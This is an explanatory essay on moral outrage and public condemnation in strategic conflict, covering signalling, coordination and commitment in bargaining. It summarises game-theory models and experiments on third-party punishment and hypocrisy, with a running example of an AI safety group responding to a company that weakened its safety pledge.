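# Moral outrage in strategic conflict: signal, coordination device and failure of persuasion

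## What a public condemnation does and who hears it

Moral outrage is anger, often mixed with disgust, at a perceived breach of a moral standard. People feel it on behalf of strangers as well as themselves, and often voice it publicly in speeches, petitions, open letters and widely shared posts. Psychologists have mostly studied outrage as an emotion, while philosophers have asked when it is justified. Work that draws on economics and evolutionary biology treats expressing outrage publicly as a move in a conflict that changes what other people believe, and therefore what they do. A denunciation may reveal something about the person who makes it, or make it hard for that person to back down later. It may also lead supporters to join one side at the same time, or make the accused more resistant. Researchers disagree about how much each effect matters, and so do campaigners, who must decide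 whether to denounce an opponent or reason with one.

### The feeling, the statement and the penalty

People use "outrage" loosely in everyday speech. Piovarchy and Siskind point out in *A Modest Defense of Somewhat Selective Outrage* (2025) that people who complain of someone's "selective outrage" often mean harsh criticism or blame, and would not be satisfied to hear that the person was merely angry. This loose usage causes trouble in an argument about strategy, because evidence about a feeling does not automatically apply to a public act.

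Psychologists disagree about what moral outrage consists of. *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (2010) separates anger at the violation of a moral standard from personal anger, which is anger at harm to oneself. The researchers thought no questionnaire could tell the two apart, so they varied whether the participant or a stranger was excluded and whether the exclusion was fair. Salerno and Peter-Hagene, in *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments*, argue that outrage also involves disgust. They asked 102 people to read about either a sexual assault or a church that picketed military funerals. Anger predicted moral outrage only among readers who also reported fairly strong disgust, about 3.9 on a five-point scale, and disgust predicted it only alongside at least moderate anger. In a mock-jury study with 118 students, disgust predicted outrage at every level of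 anger. Both of their studies relied on self-reported emotions, so they show which feelings occur together but are weaker evidence of which one produces outrage.

Condemnation here means publicly declaring someone's conduct wrong, whether or not the speaker feels outrage. *Mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) uses the word more broadly, to cover both judging wrongdoers and punishing them. Punishment imposes a loss on the wrongdoer. Researchers call it third-party punishment when the punisher accepts a loss to penalise a wrong done to someone else.

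Outrage, public condemnation and punishment can each occur without the others. An accountant who discovers that her firm cheats its pensioners may be furious for years and tell nobody. A party spokesman may denounce a rival's expenses because it is his job, and feel no anger. Piovarchy and Siskind imagine a candidate, George, who voices outrage at Al's behaviour but ignores the same behaviour in Ralph because he hopes to split the vote between them. A tax office can charge a penalty for late payment without anger or public condemnation. In the experiments reported in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), a bystander could simply pay to punish a player who had refused to share money.

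Condemnation can itself hurt its target, which blurs the line between condemning and punishing. Most people hate to learn that others think badly of them, and the target of a denunciation can lose friends or customers even if the speaker does nothing more. The distinction is between the declaration itself and any further penalty, such as a boycott or a fine, that the condemner or somebody else may add.

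### Condemner, target, allies and onlookers

DeScioli and Kurzban describe a moral dispute as a game with at least three players: an actor, a second party whom the action affects, and a third party who judges the actor and may step in. They cite US crime statistics for 1993 to 1999 showing that third parties were present at 72% of assaults and that roughly half became involved.

Describing a public campaign requires a finer division of the parties. The condemner is the person or group who condemns, and the target is the one whose conduct is at issue. Allies already side with the condemner, while onlookers have yet to take a side. Victims have no fixed role, since they may speak for themselves or leave that to others. In a dispute about a future risk, there may be no victims yet.

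People condemn others publicly because onlookers might take their side. In *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (2016), DeScioli imagines someone alone on a desert island with a large man who threatens to kill them for their food. Telling the man that threats are wrong is useless. With fifty other people on the island, the same words might bring dozens of armed defenders. DeScioli and Kurzban note that condemnation can also fail, since others may not believe the accusation, the condemner's own record may expose them to a counter-accusation, and targets typically respond with denial and retaliation.

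Suppose an AI safety advocacy group learns that a company has dropped its promise to stop training a more powerful system if it could not show the system to be safe. The company now says it will decide case by case, because its competitors have made no such promise. The group can denounce the company publicly, press it privately, or say nothing.

AI companies' safety commitments have led to several disputes of this sort. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* publicly criticised the change and tied it to a wider weakening of commitments as profit incentives grow. GovAI's analysis of the new policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that the company was keeping all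 existing protections and adding regular risk reports. It also gave Anthropic's reason for the change, that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). A third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

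If the imagined group publishes a statement calling the company's decision a betrayal, all four parties will hear it. The group's donors may be delighted. Legislators who had never heard of the promise will learn that someone thinks it mattered, though some will see only another quarrel among specialists. The executives may stop returning the group's calls. Employees who argued against the change may find the statement useful in the next meeting, or may side with colleagues whom outsiders are calling dishonest.

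A private letter avoids most of these risks, but onlookers learn nothing from it and the executives can ignore it with few consequences. Silence is risky too. Piovarchy and Siskind argue that when a breach of an established norm passes without outrage, others considering the same breach may conclude they could get away with it.

Effects can also differ over time. In a literature review that Penn State publicised, psychologists acknowledged that viral blaming tends to hurt the blamer, but pointed to cases where positive change came later.

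### A few ideas from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), O'Connor describes a game as consisting of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. Payoffs represent whatever the players care about, which for the advocacy group would include the company's future conduct, the group's standing with donors, and its access to people inside the company.

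An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

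In a coordination problem, each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and more than one equilibrium is possible. Drivers, for example, care little whether everyone keeps left or right as long as everyone does the same. The stag hunt adds the risk that a partner won't turn up. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 3 each, a hunter who hunts hares gets 2 regardless, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other hunter turns up, hunting stag is worth 3p on average, so it beats hunting hares only when p is above two-thirds. A hunter can prefer the joint hunt and still choose hares because he doubts his partner. A legislator who would criticise the company alongside thirty colleagues, but not alone, is in much the same position.

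The distinction also matters for the company's excuse. If the company would keep its promise once its rivals had made the same one, it is in something like a stag hunt, and pressure on the whole industry might restore the promise. If it would prefer to break its promise even if its rivals kept theirs, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty or an enforceable rule would help.

Coordination often requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten employees may each have noticed that their manager pads his expenses, and each may suspect that the other nine have not. When one of them mentions it at a staff meeting, they all learn that the others know, and a joint complaint becomes much less risky, even though nobody has learned anything new about the manager.

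*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) defines cheap talk as claims that are not verifiable, binding or directly costly. "I'm sorry" is an everyday example. O'Connor explains that a group which forgave everyone who said it would soon attract people who apologise and then offend again. An apology is harder to exploit if it takes effort. Suppose that making amends takes an effort worth 5, and that membership of the group is worth 1 a week. Someone who means to stay for a year gains about 52, so the effort is worthwhile. It is not worthwhile for someone who plans to cheat the group once, for a gain of 3, and then leave. Such an apology is a costly signal. It informs observers because its net cost is lower for people who have the quality it signals. If sincere and insincere people found the apology equally worthwhile, it would reveal nothing, however much effort it took.

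Cheap talk can still be believable when the speaker's interests happen to favour honesty, and whether they do can depend on who is listening. Farrell and Gibbons consider a firm that wants bond raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor. To illustrate with invented numbers, when profits are high, the firm gains 3 with the raters and loses 1 with the union by telling the truth. When profits are low, it loses 1 with the raters and gains 3 with the union. Neither audience can trust a private claim, because the firm would lie to the raters when profits are low and to the union when profits are high. If the firm addresses both at once, it gains 3 − 1 = 2 from honesty in either case, so both can believe what they hear.

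A second audience can also destroy honest communication. Referees write more frankly when the candidate will not read the letter, and diplomats who negotiate in public may end up only posturing. In private, the advocacy group could tell the company that it would accept a partial repair and tell its donors that it would accept nothing less than the original promise, but in a public statement it has to tell both the same thing.

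A commitment is a step that makes it hard or impossible to back down later. Someone who wants to stop smoking may tell every colleague, so that a lapse will be embarrassing. Safety promises are meant to work the same way. An Anthropic board member quoted by Semafor compared the company's old policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", after Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The company later changed the policy, which shows that a commitment can be weak when whoever made it is free to undo it.

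### Three views of outrage

On one view, expressing outrage shows observers how whoever expresses it is likely to behave, and makes it harder for them to back down. *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*, a Live Science article by one of Jordan's team, gives an office example in which Dan punishes Ted for browsing Facebook at work, and their colleague Charlotte concludes that Dan will not slack off on a project with her. The advocacy group's denunciation might likewise persuade donors that the group would not itself trade safety for money. The group could also hardly speak of betrayal and then announce a month later that a minor concession had settled the matter, and a company that understands this may offer more.

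Another view emphasises coordination. Many people may already disapprove of what the company did and be waiting to see whether anyone else will act. A public denunciation gives them a shared target and a time to act. DeScioli sees this as close to the purpose of moral judgment itself, which lets observers of a quarrel take the same side. Piovarchy and Siskind apply a similar idea to how norms are maintained. People willing to enforce norms have limited time and money, and many others behave well only while enough of their neighbours do. Outrage focuses the enforcers' efforts on one breach before it encourages others.

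Sceptics argue that outrage fails to persuade. Executives who might have listened to an argument about risk hear an attack on their character and defend themselves. The statement may have no effect on them, or it may leave them more attached to the new policy. In the sceptics' view, the group's allies enjoy the denunciation and mistake their own approval for progress.

More than one of these views can be true, partly because they concern different listeners. The same statement could raise the group's standing with donors, draw in two other organisations and harden the executives' resistance. Piovarchy and Siskind describe outrage as at once a signal, a means of coordination and a deterrent. But the views differ on three questions of fact.

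Outrage loses its value as a signal if anyone can easily express it, and a denunciation on social media takes a minute. The philosophers Tosi and Warmke, whose work Piovarchy and Siskind discuss, warn that people who use moral talk to promote themselves make listeners cynical even about sincere speakers. This is less of a problem for coordination, because a rallying point has to be visible, and an insincere one may work almost as well. Outrage can also work as a commitment even when it is easy to express, as long as it is hard to take back.

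If condemnation commits a group to its position, executives who see that the group cannot retreat should sometimes concede. The sceptics expect executives to become more resistant. Those who see condemnation as a way to coordinate other people can accept either response, provided that enough of those people act, because a legislature can bind a company even if its managers remain unconvinced.

The coordination view depends most heavily on whether onlookers join. If the denunciation reaches only people who already agreed with it, the group has given up its access to the company without gaining new support. But if legislators or the company's own engineers join, their support may be worth the loss of a few private meetings.

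## Condemnation as evidence of the condemner's character

A bystander who punishes a wrong done to a stranger spends time or money, risks a quarrel, and usually gets nothing back from the stranger. If the wrongdoer behaves better afterwards, everyone benefits, including those who kept out of it. One explanation for why people still intervene is that observers conclude they are trustworthy and reward them later. Observers will keep doing this only if their conclusion is right. Jordan and colleagues worked out when it would be right, then tested their answer in games played for real money.

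### Why punishing may cost a trustworthy person less

In their model, a Signaller decides whether to give up some of her own payoff to punish someone who has treated a third person selfishly. A Chooser sees what she did and decides whether to take her as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning they do best by cooperating when a partner trusts them, while the rest are exploiters, who do best by cheating. Trustworthiness here is a matter of incentives and has little to do with virtue. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers is trustworthy in this sense even if she dislikes them all. The Chooser gains from a trustworthy partner and loses from an exploiter, but cannot see which type a Signaller is.

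On any given occasion, a Signaller loses either less or more by punishing than she gains by being chosen. Suppose she gains 3 by being chosen and loses either 1 or 5 by punishing. If Choosers accept only punishers, punishing leaves her 2 ahead when the loss is 1 and 2 behind when it is 5, so she punishes only when the loss is small. This is equally true of trustworthy people and exploiters. They differ only in how often they face the small loss, and the argument depends on trustworthy people facing it more often.

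Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why trustworthy people might find punishing more worthwhile. The first is that punishing a wrong deters later ones, which can benefit the punisher if the victim returns the favour or if a leader rewards people who keep order. The same arrangements reward honesty. A shopkeeper who expects to serve the same town for thirty years has a motive both to deal fairly and to drive out a swindler, because grateful neighbours will keep buying from her. A trader passing through has neither motive. The second reason is that trustworthy people attract more partners, who can shield them from retaliation or join in the punishing. In one set of computer simulations, the researchers let each Signaller lose less by punishing as more Choosers accepted her, instead of fixing the loss in advance, and punishing still evolved.

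### When the signal is worth believing

Punishing can work as a signal only if the Chooser expects to gain by accepting a Signaller who punishes and to lose by accepting one who does not. If Choosers expect to lose by accepting punishers, they turn them away, and the money spent on punishing is wasted. If they expect to gain even by accepting non-punishers, they accept everybody, and nobody needs to spend money on a signal.

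Both conditions compare two ratios. Let *b* be the share of Signallers who are trustworthy multiplied by what a Chooser gains by accepting one, and let *c* be the share who are exploiters multiplied by what a Chooser loses by accepting one. Let *t* be the chance that a trustworthy Signaller faces the small cost, and *e* the chance that an exploiter does. A Chooser benefits from accepting punishers when *t*/*e* > *c*/*b*, and from refusing non-punishers when (1 − *e*)/(1 − *t*) > *b*/*c*.

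Suppose that half of Signallers are trustworthy, and that the Chooser gains 2 by accepting a trustworthy one and loses 4 by accepting an exploiter. Suppose also that 40% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploiters lose little by punishing, and that only they punish. Out of 100 Signallers, 20 trustworthy people and 5 exploiters will then punish. Accepting all 25 brings the Chooser 20 × 2 − 5 × 4 = 20, which averages +0.2 per Signaller met, or +0.8 per punisher. The other 75 are 30 trustworthy people and 45 exploiters. Accepting them would bring 30 × 2 − 45 × 4 = −120, which averages −1.2 per Signaller met, or −1.6 per non-punisher. The signal works because the Chooser gains by accepting punishers and would lose by accepting non-punishers.

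The signal is far from perfect, since one punisher in five is an exploiter and most trustworthy people do not punish. It is still useful because a Chooser with these payoffs breaks even when two-thirds of the people she accepts are trustworthy, and 80% of punishers are, compared with 40% of non-punishers. Without a signal, she would lose 1 on average by accepting a random Signaller, so she would have to refuse everyone. Jordan and colleagues show that when accepting at random loses on average and both conditions hold, signalling by punishing is the only stable equilibrium.

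Small changes in the numbers can stop punishment from working as a signal. If punishing were easy for 30% of exploiters, accepting punishers would bring Choosers −0.2 per Signaller met, and they would stop trusting punishers. This is a risk when anyone can express outrage easily. If instead an exploiter lowered the Chooser's payoff by only 1, accepting non-punishers would bring +0.15, and she would accept everyone. Punishing is therefore most informative when misplaced trust does a lot of harm and few untrustworthy people find it easy to punish.

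The value of punishment as evidence also depends on what else the Chooser can see. Helping a stranger is probably better evidence than punishing on a stranger's behalf, because helping and repaying trust both mean giving something up for another person's benefit. Suppose, in the example, that helping is a small sacrifice for 80% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploiters, regardless of how much they would sacrifice by punishing. If Signallers help and punish whenever the sacrifice is small, 84% of those who help but do not punish are trustworthy, compared with only 47% of those who punish but do not help. Choosers should then go by helping and ignore punishing, so Signallers have no reason to punish as a signal.

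### The experiment

To test these predictions, Jordan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first stage, one player decided whether to share money with another, and an unaffected third player could pay to punish a refusal. The second stage paired a Signaller from the first stage with a Chooser, who knew what the Signaller had done and decided how much money to send her. The researchers tripled whatever the Chooser sent, and the Signaller decided how much to give back. The Signaller had been able only to punish in 397 pairs, only to help by sharing in 409, and to do both in 393, each with a different set of people.

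When punishing was the only possible signal, 41% of Signallers punished. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. Punishers deserved this trust, returning 8 points more of what they received. When Signallers could also help, only 30% punished, and the extra share that Choosers sent punishers shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for who had helped. Punishers also returned no larger a share than non-punishers did.

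Helping kept its value as a signal when Signallers could also punish, and about four in five helped in either case. In the helping-only condition, Choosers sent helpers 39 points more than non-helpers, and helpers returned 25 points more. Even when punishing was the only signal available, it earned less than half as much extra trust as helping did and predicted about a third as much extra repayment. Differences in what observers knew about helping may explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether punishers gain a better reputation. One that found a large gain gave observers no information about helping, while one that found little gain did.

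*Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* proposes instead that people punish mistreatment of others to protect themselves, because in the small communities where humans evolved, someone who mistreated a neighbour might well mistreat them next. If so, observers might treat a punisher well because she looks dangerous to cross. Jordan and colleagues tested this by replacing the second stage with an ultimatum game, in which the Signaller could reject a low offer and leave both players with nothing. Choosers therefore had a reason to be generous to a vengeful partner, yet they gave punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 points more in a rerun of the trust game. Observers seem to have read punishment mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, although self-protection could still be part of why people punish.

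The experiment did not test the premise about costs, because the researchers did not make punishing cheaper for some players than for others. They relied on whatever inclinations people brought from daily life. Punishers were more trustworthy, and Choosers expected them to be. A strict upbringing that taught people both to keep their word and to tell others off could produce the same pattern, even if punishing cost everyone the same.

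### Outrage with nobody watching

People who are furious at how someone has treated a stranger rarely feel that they are signalling anything about themselves, and some will punish even when nobody can find out. Jordan and Rand (2019) argue in *Signaling when no one is watching* that reputation can still explain this behaviour, because it is at stake so often that people do better by acting as though it always were. Checking for observers takes effort, and a person who visibly checks before taking a moral stand looks calculating. If people follow this rule of thumb, their anger in private should still be stronger when condemning the offender publicly would have done more for their reputation.

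Jordan and Rand illustrate this with an office collection for a homeless charity. An employee misses it because she is in a meeting, and later hears a well-off colleague say that he never helps homeless people because they are lazy. Condemning him would show her other colleagues that she cares, which is more useful to her because they haven't seen her donate. Jordan and Rand predict that she will also be angrier than usual that evening at a stranger who insults a homeless person in the street, even though none of her colleagues are there.

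They tested this in seven anonymous experiments with 8,440 people. Participants rated their outrage at a player who had kept 30 cents instead of splitting it. Some also had 30 cents of their own to share with somebody else, which would have been a better way to show generosity if anyone had been watching. Those with no chance to share reported average outrage of 35.2 out of 100, compared with 30.2 among those who had one. One experiment checked for the reverse effect and found that the chance to express outrage did not make people share less. In four further sets of results, covering 6,076 people who could pay to punish anonymously, participants also punished more when they could not share.

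A five-point gap is small, about a sixth of the typical spread between people's ratings. But the offence was identical in both conditions, so something other than its seriousness affected the ratings. Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain the gap. In the seventh experiment, 83% of participants understood that the other players could not affect their pay, and the gap remained when Jordan and Rand analysed only those participants. People who had just kept their own money might also have been more lenient towards someone else who did the same. A follow-up to one experiment, which gave all its participants a chance to share, provided some evidence that this does not fully explain the gap.

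Jordan and Rand acknowledge that participants may have felt equally angry in both conditions and only been more eager to say so in one of them. The evidence that participants followed a rule of thumb is also mixed. Less reflective people, who should rely on such rules more, were more affected than others by the chance to share when punishing cost money, but not when they only had to rate their outrage. Perhaps reflective people saw no reason to correct the habit when it cost them nothing.

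### Do observers prefer people who help the victim?

Someone who sees a theft can punish the thief or compensate the victim. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) compared these responses in 24 studies with 21,296 participants. In the basic game, player A takes 50 cents from player B, and player C can spend 10 cents either to take 50 cents from A or to give 50 cents to B. Participants, even those who said they would have punished, judged a C who compensated the victim to be more moral and trustworthy than a C who punished. Multiplying the sums by 10,000 made no difference. When participants were told that C was immoral and asked what C would do, 93% guessed that C would punish.

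The preference for people who compensate victims over people who punish wrongdoers also held outside the game. In a story about an employee unfairly denied promotion, participants rated a boss who fired the responsible manager at 5.8 out of 9 for trustworthiness. They rated a boss who promoted and compensated the employee at 7.5, and one who also fired the manager at 7.65. Ethical Systems' *What Leaders Signal to Workers When They Compensate Victims*, a first-person account of the research, partly explains this by suggesting that people have prominent motives for punishing other than wanting to help. Someone who attacks a wrongdoer may dislike him or want his job, whereas selfish reasons for compensating a stranger are harder to think of.

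These findings limit the claim that condemnation shows good character, but they do not refute it. The 2016 model itself implies that more direct help will be a stronger signal of good character than punishment. Participants also thought well of punishers, rating them above the midpoint of the scale, though lower than compensators. The findings on actual conduct are weaker than those on reputation. When asked how much of a hypothetical sum they would return to someone who had trusted them, compensators offered about 5% more than punishers in one study and 2% more in its replication, where the difference could easily have been due to chance.

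Participants thought the boss who fired the manager was better suited to be a tough, competent leader than the boss who only compensated the employee. When Dhaliwal and colleagues asked people which response they would choose to gain a reputation for toughness, 61% chose punishment, while 78% chose compensation when the goal was a reputation for warmth. A denunciation could therefore help a campaigning group that wants to look tough, even with supporters who would prefer a kinder person as a friend.

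The advocacy group in the AI example has no victim to compensate yet, but it can still show its motives more clearly by refusing a grant from the company than by denouncing it. Donors who already know about the refusal will learn less about the group's character from an angry statement.

### Do people compete by punishing?

If punishing wins partners, people should punish more heavily when they are competing to be chosen. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested this with 902 people, who could each spend up to 45 cents responding to an unfair division of money. About half could punish the person responsible, and the rest could help the person who had received the unfair share. Some knew that nobody would learn what they did, others knew that their next partner would see it, and a third group knew that a bystander would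 use it to choose between them and a rival.

People spent more when someone would see their decision. Competition increased spending further, but by too little to distinguish from chance, which goes against the simplest version of the signalling account. But competition did not clearly increase helping either, although earlier experiments had found that it made people more generous. Batistoni and colleagues point to the prize as a possible reason, since the chosen player in the earlier work was sure of receiving new money, while in theirs the chosen player entered a trust game in which the partner might send nothing. The prize may have been too uncertain to compete for, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about punishment in particular.

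Their other results support the idea that punishing is a real but weak signal. Bystanders choosing between two rivals picked the one who had spent more on punishing in 36 of the 56 cases where the amounts differed, and the one who had spent more on helping in 63 of 65. People who spent more on punishing also returned more of the money that bystanders entrusted to them. But people who spent nothing on punishing were not especially untrustworthy, whereas those who spent nothing on helping were. On this evidence, an onlooker has reason to trust someone who punishes slightly more, but little reason to distrust someone who doesn't.

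### Blame as a statement of commitment

In most of these experiments, a person paid to reduce someone else's earnings. But public condemnation usually consists of words, so the argument needs an extra step to cover it. The philosophers Shoemaker and Vargas (2019) provide one in *Moral torch fishing* by arguing that signalling is what makes something blame. Other theories define blame by its content, for instance as an angry feeling or a change in a relationship, and then need awkward revisions to deal with counterexamples. Shoemaker and Vargas define it by its function, as "the signaling of the blamer's commitments" (quoted in Chislenko), which include a commitment to enforcing them.

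In the 2016 model, a Chooser uses the signal to judge whether a Signaller will repay trust. Blame in Shoemaker and Vargas's sense instead shows which norms a person holds and will stand up for. Trustworthiness and commitment to a norm often go together, but someone may be sincerely committed to fair wages and still be a bad risk for a loan. A donor who reads the advocacy group's denunciation can reasonably conclude that the group cares about broken safety promises, but not that it spends donations carefully.

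Licon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Moral Praise and Moral Criticism*, argues that criticism from a stranger is more likely to be sincere than praise, because criticism gives its target reasons to retaliate that praise does not. It threatens his picture of himself as a good person, invites others to punish him, and may scare off people who would have worked with him. Licon concedes that third parties may punish people for either praise or criticism, as when a man in a strongly Democratic district loses most of his customers for calling Trump supporters brave. He also limits the argument to Western societies, where most of the supporting studies took place.

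Critics risk retaliation, but criticism signals a quality only if people who have that quality lose less by criticizing. A competitor who hopes to take a company's customers may be willing to risk its anger, and can denounce it without caring about the norm. Licon's rule is therefore most useful when the critic has nothing else to gain. The audience matters too. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* argues that expressions of blame are often cheap talk, and become costly signals when people disagree about morality. A speaker who condemns factory farming risks almost nothing at a meeting of vegans, but could lose friends in a town that depends on a meat-packing plant.

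### Why people resent hypocrites

A hypocrite condemns others for what he does himself. People could plausibly dislike him because his words contradict his conduct, because he may lack self-control, or because he knows that what he does is wrong. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, propose another reason, that his condemnation misleads people about how he behaves. If that is the real objection, listeners must have been treating condemnation as evidence of the condemner's good conduct.

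Studies by Jordan and her colleagues suggest that listeners treat condemnation as evidence of the condemner's good character. People thought better of someone who condemned a wrong, and a statement like "cheating is disgusting" persuaded them more than a direct claim like "I never cheat". Condemnation is less obviously a boast because it seems to be about somebody else. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied outright about their own behaviour. Jordan said in a release from the Association for Psychological Science, *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, that hypocrites gain an undeserved reputation at the expense of the people they condemn.

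The most telling comparison is with honest hypocrites, who condemn a practice but admit to doing it. They are as inconsistent, weak-willed and aware of doing wrong as ordinary hypocrites, but they don't give a false impression of themselves. People judged them no worse than those who did the same thing and condemned nobody, according to a statement by Jordan quoted in ZME Science (2017). She concluded that false signalling accounts for all of the dislike of hypocrites. That may go slightly too far, because a confession is itself a sign of honesty and could make up for other faults that people still mind.

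Philosophers have used the same idea to explain why societies object to hypocrisy. Piovarchy, in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, argues that blame helps people track who is committed to which norms, and that unchallenged hypocrites make blame a less reliable guide for everyone. Schaefer and Jeffers modelled moral communication as a game with true and false signals. According to the University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025), they argue that understanding the purpose of hypocrisy complaints helps to separate those that protect moral communication from those that merely seek attention or political advantage.

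Resentment of hypocrites also helps to explain how mere words can be a costly signal. Suppose that condemning tax evasion improves a politician's reputation by 2, but that her reputation would fall by 10 if the press then exposed her as an evader. If she pays her taxes, she keeps the 2. If she evades them and has a 30% chance of exposure, condemning evasion lowers her reputation by 1 on average (2 − 0.3 × 10), so she does better to keep quiet. Condemning evasion does neither kind of politician any immediate harm, but the evader risks a later loss. Once her chance of exposure drops below 20%, she too gains on average from condemning evasion, and voters can no longer tell an honest politician from a careful cheat by what she condemns.

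## Outrage as a commitment in bargaining

A reputation for good character may win a condemner partners and donors, but it gives the target little reason to change course. The target is more likely to change course if it expects to suffer for refusing, but threats to punish it are often hard to believe. Suppose the advocacy group warns the company that it will campaign until the company restores its promise. The campaign will use staff and money that the group needs elsewhere. If the company holds out, the group may do better by dropping the matter, and executives who realise this can ignore the warning. Some economists think anger helps solve this problem, because an angry person carries out threats that a calm one would abandon.

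### Gaining by giving up a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. A seller who knows this has no reason to believe him when he says he won't go above $16,000. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

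The seller could still pay the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling points out that this is much harder if the buyer has made bets with many people. A public pledge is much like such a bet, with the speaker's reputation as the stake, and a company cannot pay thousands of an advocacy group's supporters to release the group from its pledge. Schelling's own example is a union whose officials persuade the members, before wage talks, that the employer could easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The officials can then truthfully tell the employer that they would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60.

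Outrage works as a commitment only if the audience can see both the original demand and the final settlement. A group that demands "a real commitment to safety" has barely committed itself, because it can say that almost any settlement meets the demand. It would find it much harder to back down from a demand that the company restore a particular clause by a particular date.

### Anger as a guarantee

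People often have to make threats without a bet or union membership to hold them to their word. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. The economist Jack Hirshleifer took up the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank made it the main argument of a book the following year. According to *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012), Frank thought that guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and that anger makes them punish cheats even when they would do better to let the matter go.

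Anger at low offers can earn a responder more money in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a share of a sum and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. With 100 to divide, a calm responder who cares only about money prefers 1 to nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 99. If low offers instead make the responder so angry that he rejects anything under 30, and the proposer knows this, she does best by offering 30 and keeping 70. The angry responder gets 29 more than the calm one without having to reject an offer.

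He gains only because the proposer recognises his temper. If she took him for a calm man, she would offer 1, he would reject it, and both would get nothing. Offering 30 guarantees her 70, while offering 1 brings her 99 if he is calm and nothing if he is angry, so she should offer 30 if she thinks the chance he is angry is above about 29%. This gives calm responders a reason to fake a temper. If so many faked it that fewer than about 29% of seemingly angry responders were really angry, proposers would go back to offering 1.

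*Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) cites some evidence that people who reject low ultimatum offers in front of observers are more likely to receive higher offers later. In the paper's own computer model, punishers can advertise that they have punished a cheat, and some of the other cheats heed the warning. With one set of payoffs, a player who cheats a punisher gains 2 and then loses 3, whereas one who heeds the warning cooperates and gets 1. Advertising helped to sustain cooperation even when it reduced the punishers' own payoffs. But this depended on enough cheats heeding the warning, since punishers gained nothing by warning players who would cheat them anyway.

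In the ultimatum example, the responder's temper is fixed before the game starts. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, propose that making a threat can help create the anger that backs it up. In their game, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 and let her keep $17, or punish her and leave them both with nothing. People in the model get angry when they do worse than they expected. If the second player expected her to grab, he is not angry and takes the $3. If he expected her to share, he gets $10 less than he expected, and may give up the $3 to deprive her of the $17.

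In the model, his satisfaction equals his own money minus θ × (his shortfall) × (her money), where θ measures how prone he is to anger. If he expected her to share and she grabs instead, accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes whenever θ is above about 0.018. A threat matters because it changes what he expects. Once he has warned her and believes she took the warning seriously, he counts on getting $13 and will be angry if she grabs.

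Dufwenberg and Li's team tested this with 294 people who played several versions of the game for money. First players shared 58% of the time when second players could send messages and 41% when they could not. In the simpler of the two types of game, first players shared after 66% of threats and 46% of other messages. When first players grabbed anyway, second players who had made a threat punished them 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had sent another message. People chose whether to threaten, so they may have done it mostly when they already felt like punishing, but the gap remained when the team controlled for differences between individuals. Even so, most people whose threats failed took the smaller sum.

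### When both sides commit

The target of a threat can make commitments too. If both sides of a negotiation over 100 have publicly sworn to accept no less than 60, their demands add up to 120. They reach no deal and get nothing, although both would have preferred an even split. Schelling thought this was a particular danger when neither side knows what the other has done, as when two negotiators post their final offers on the same day and the letters cross.

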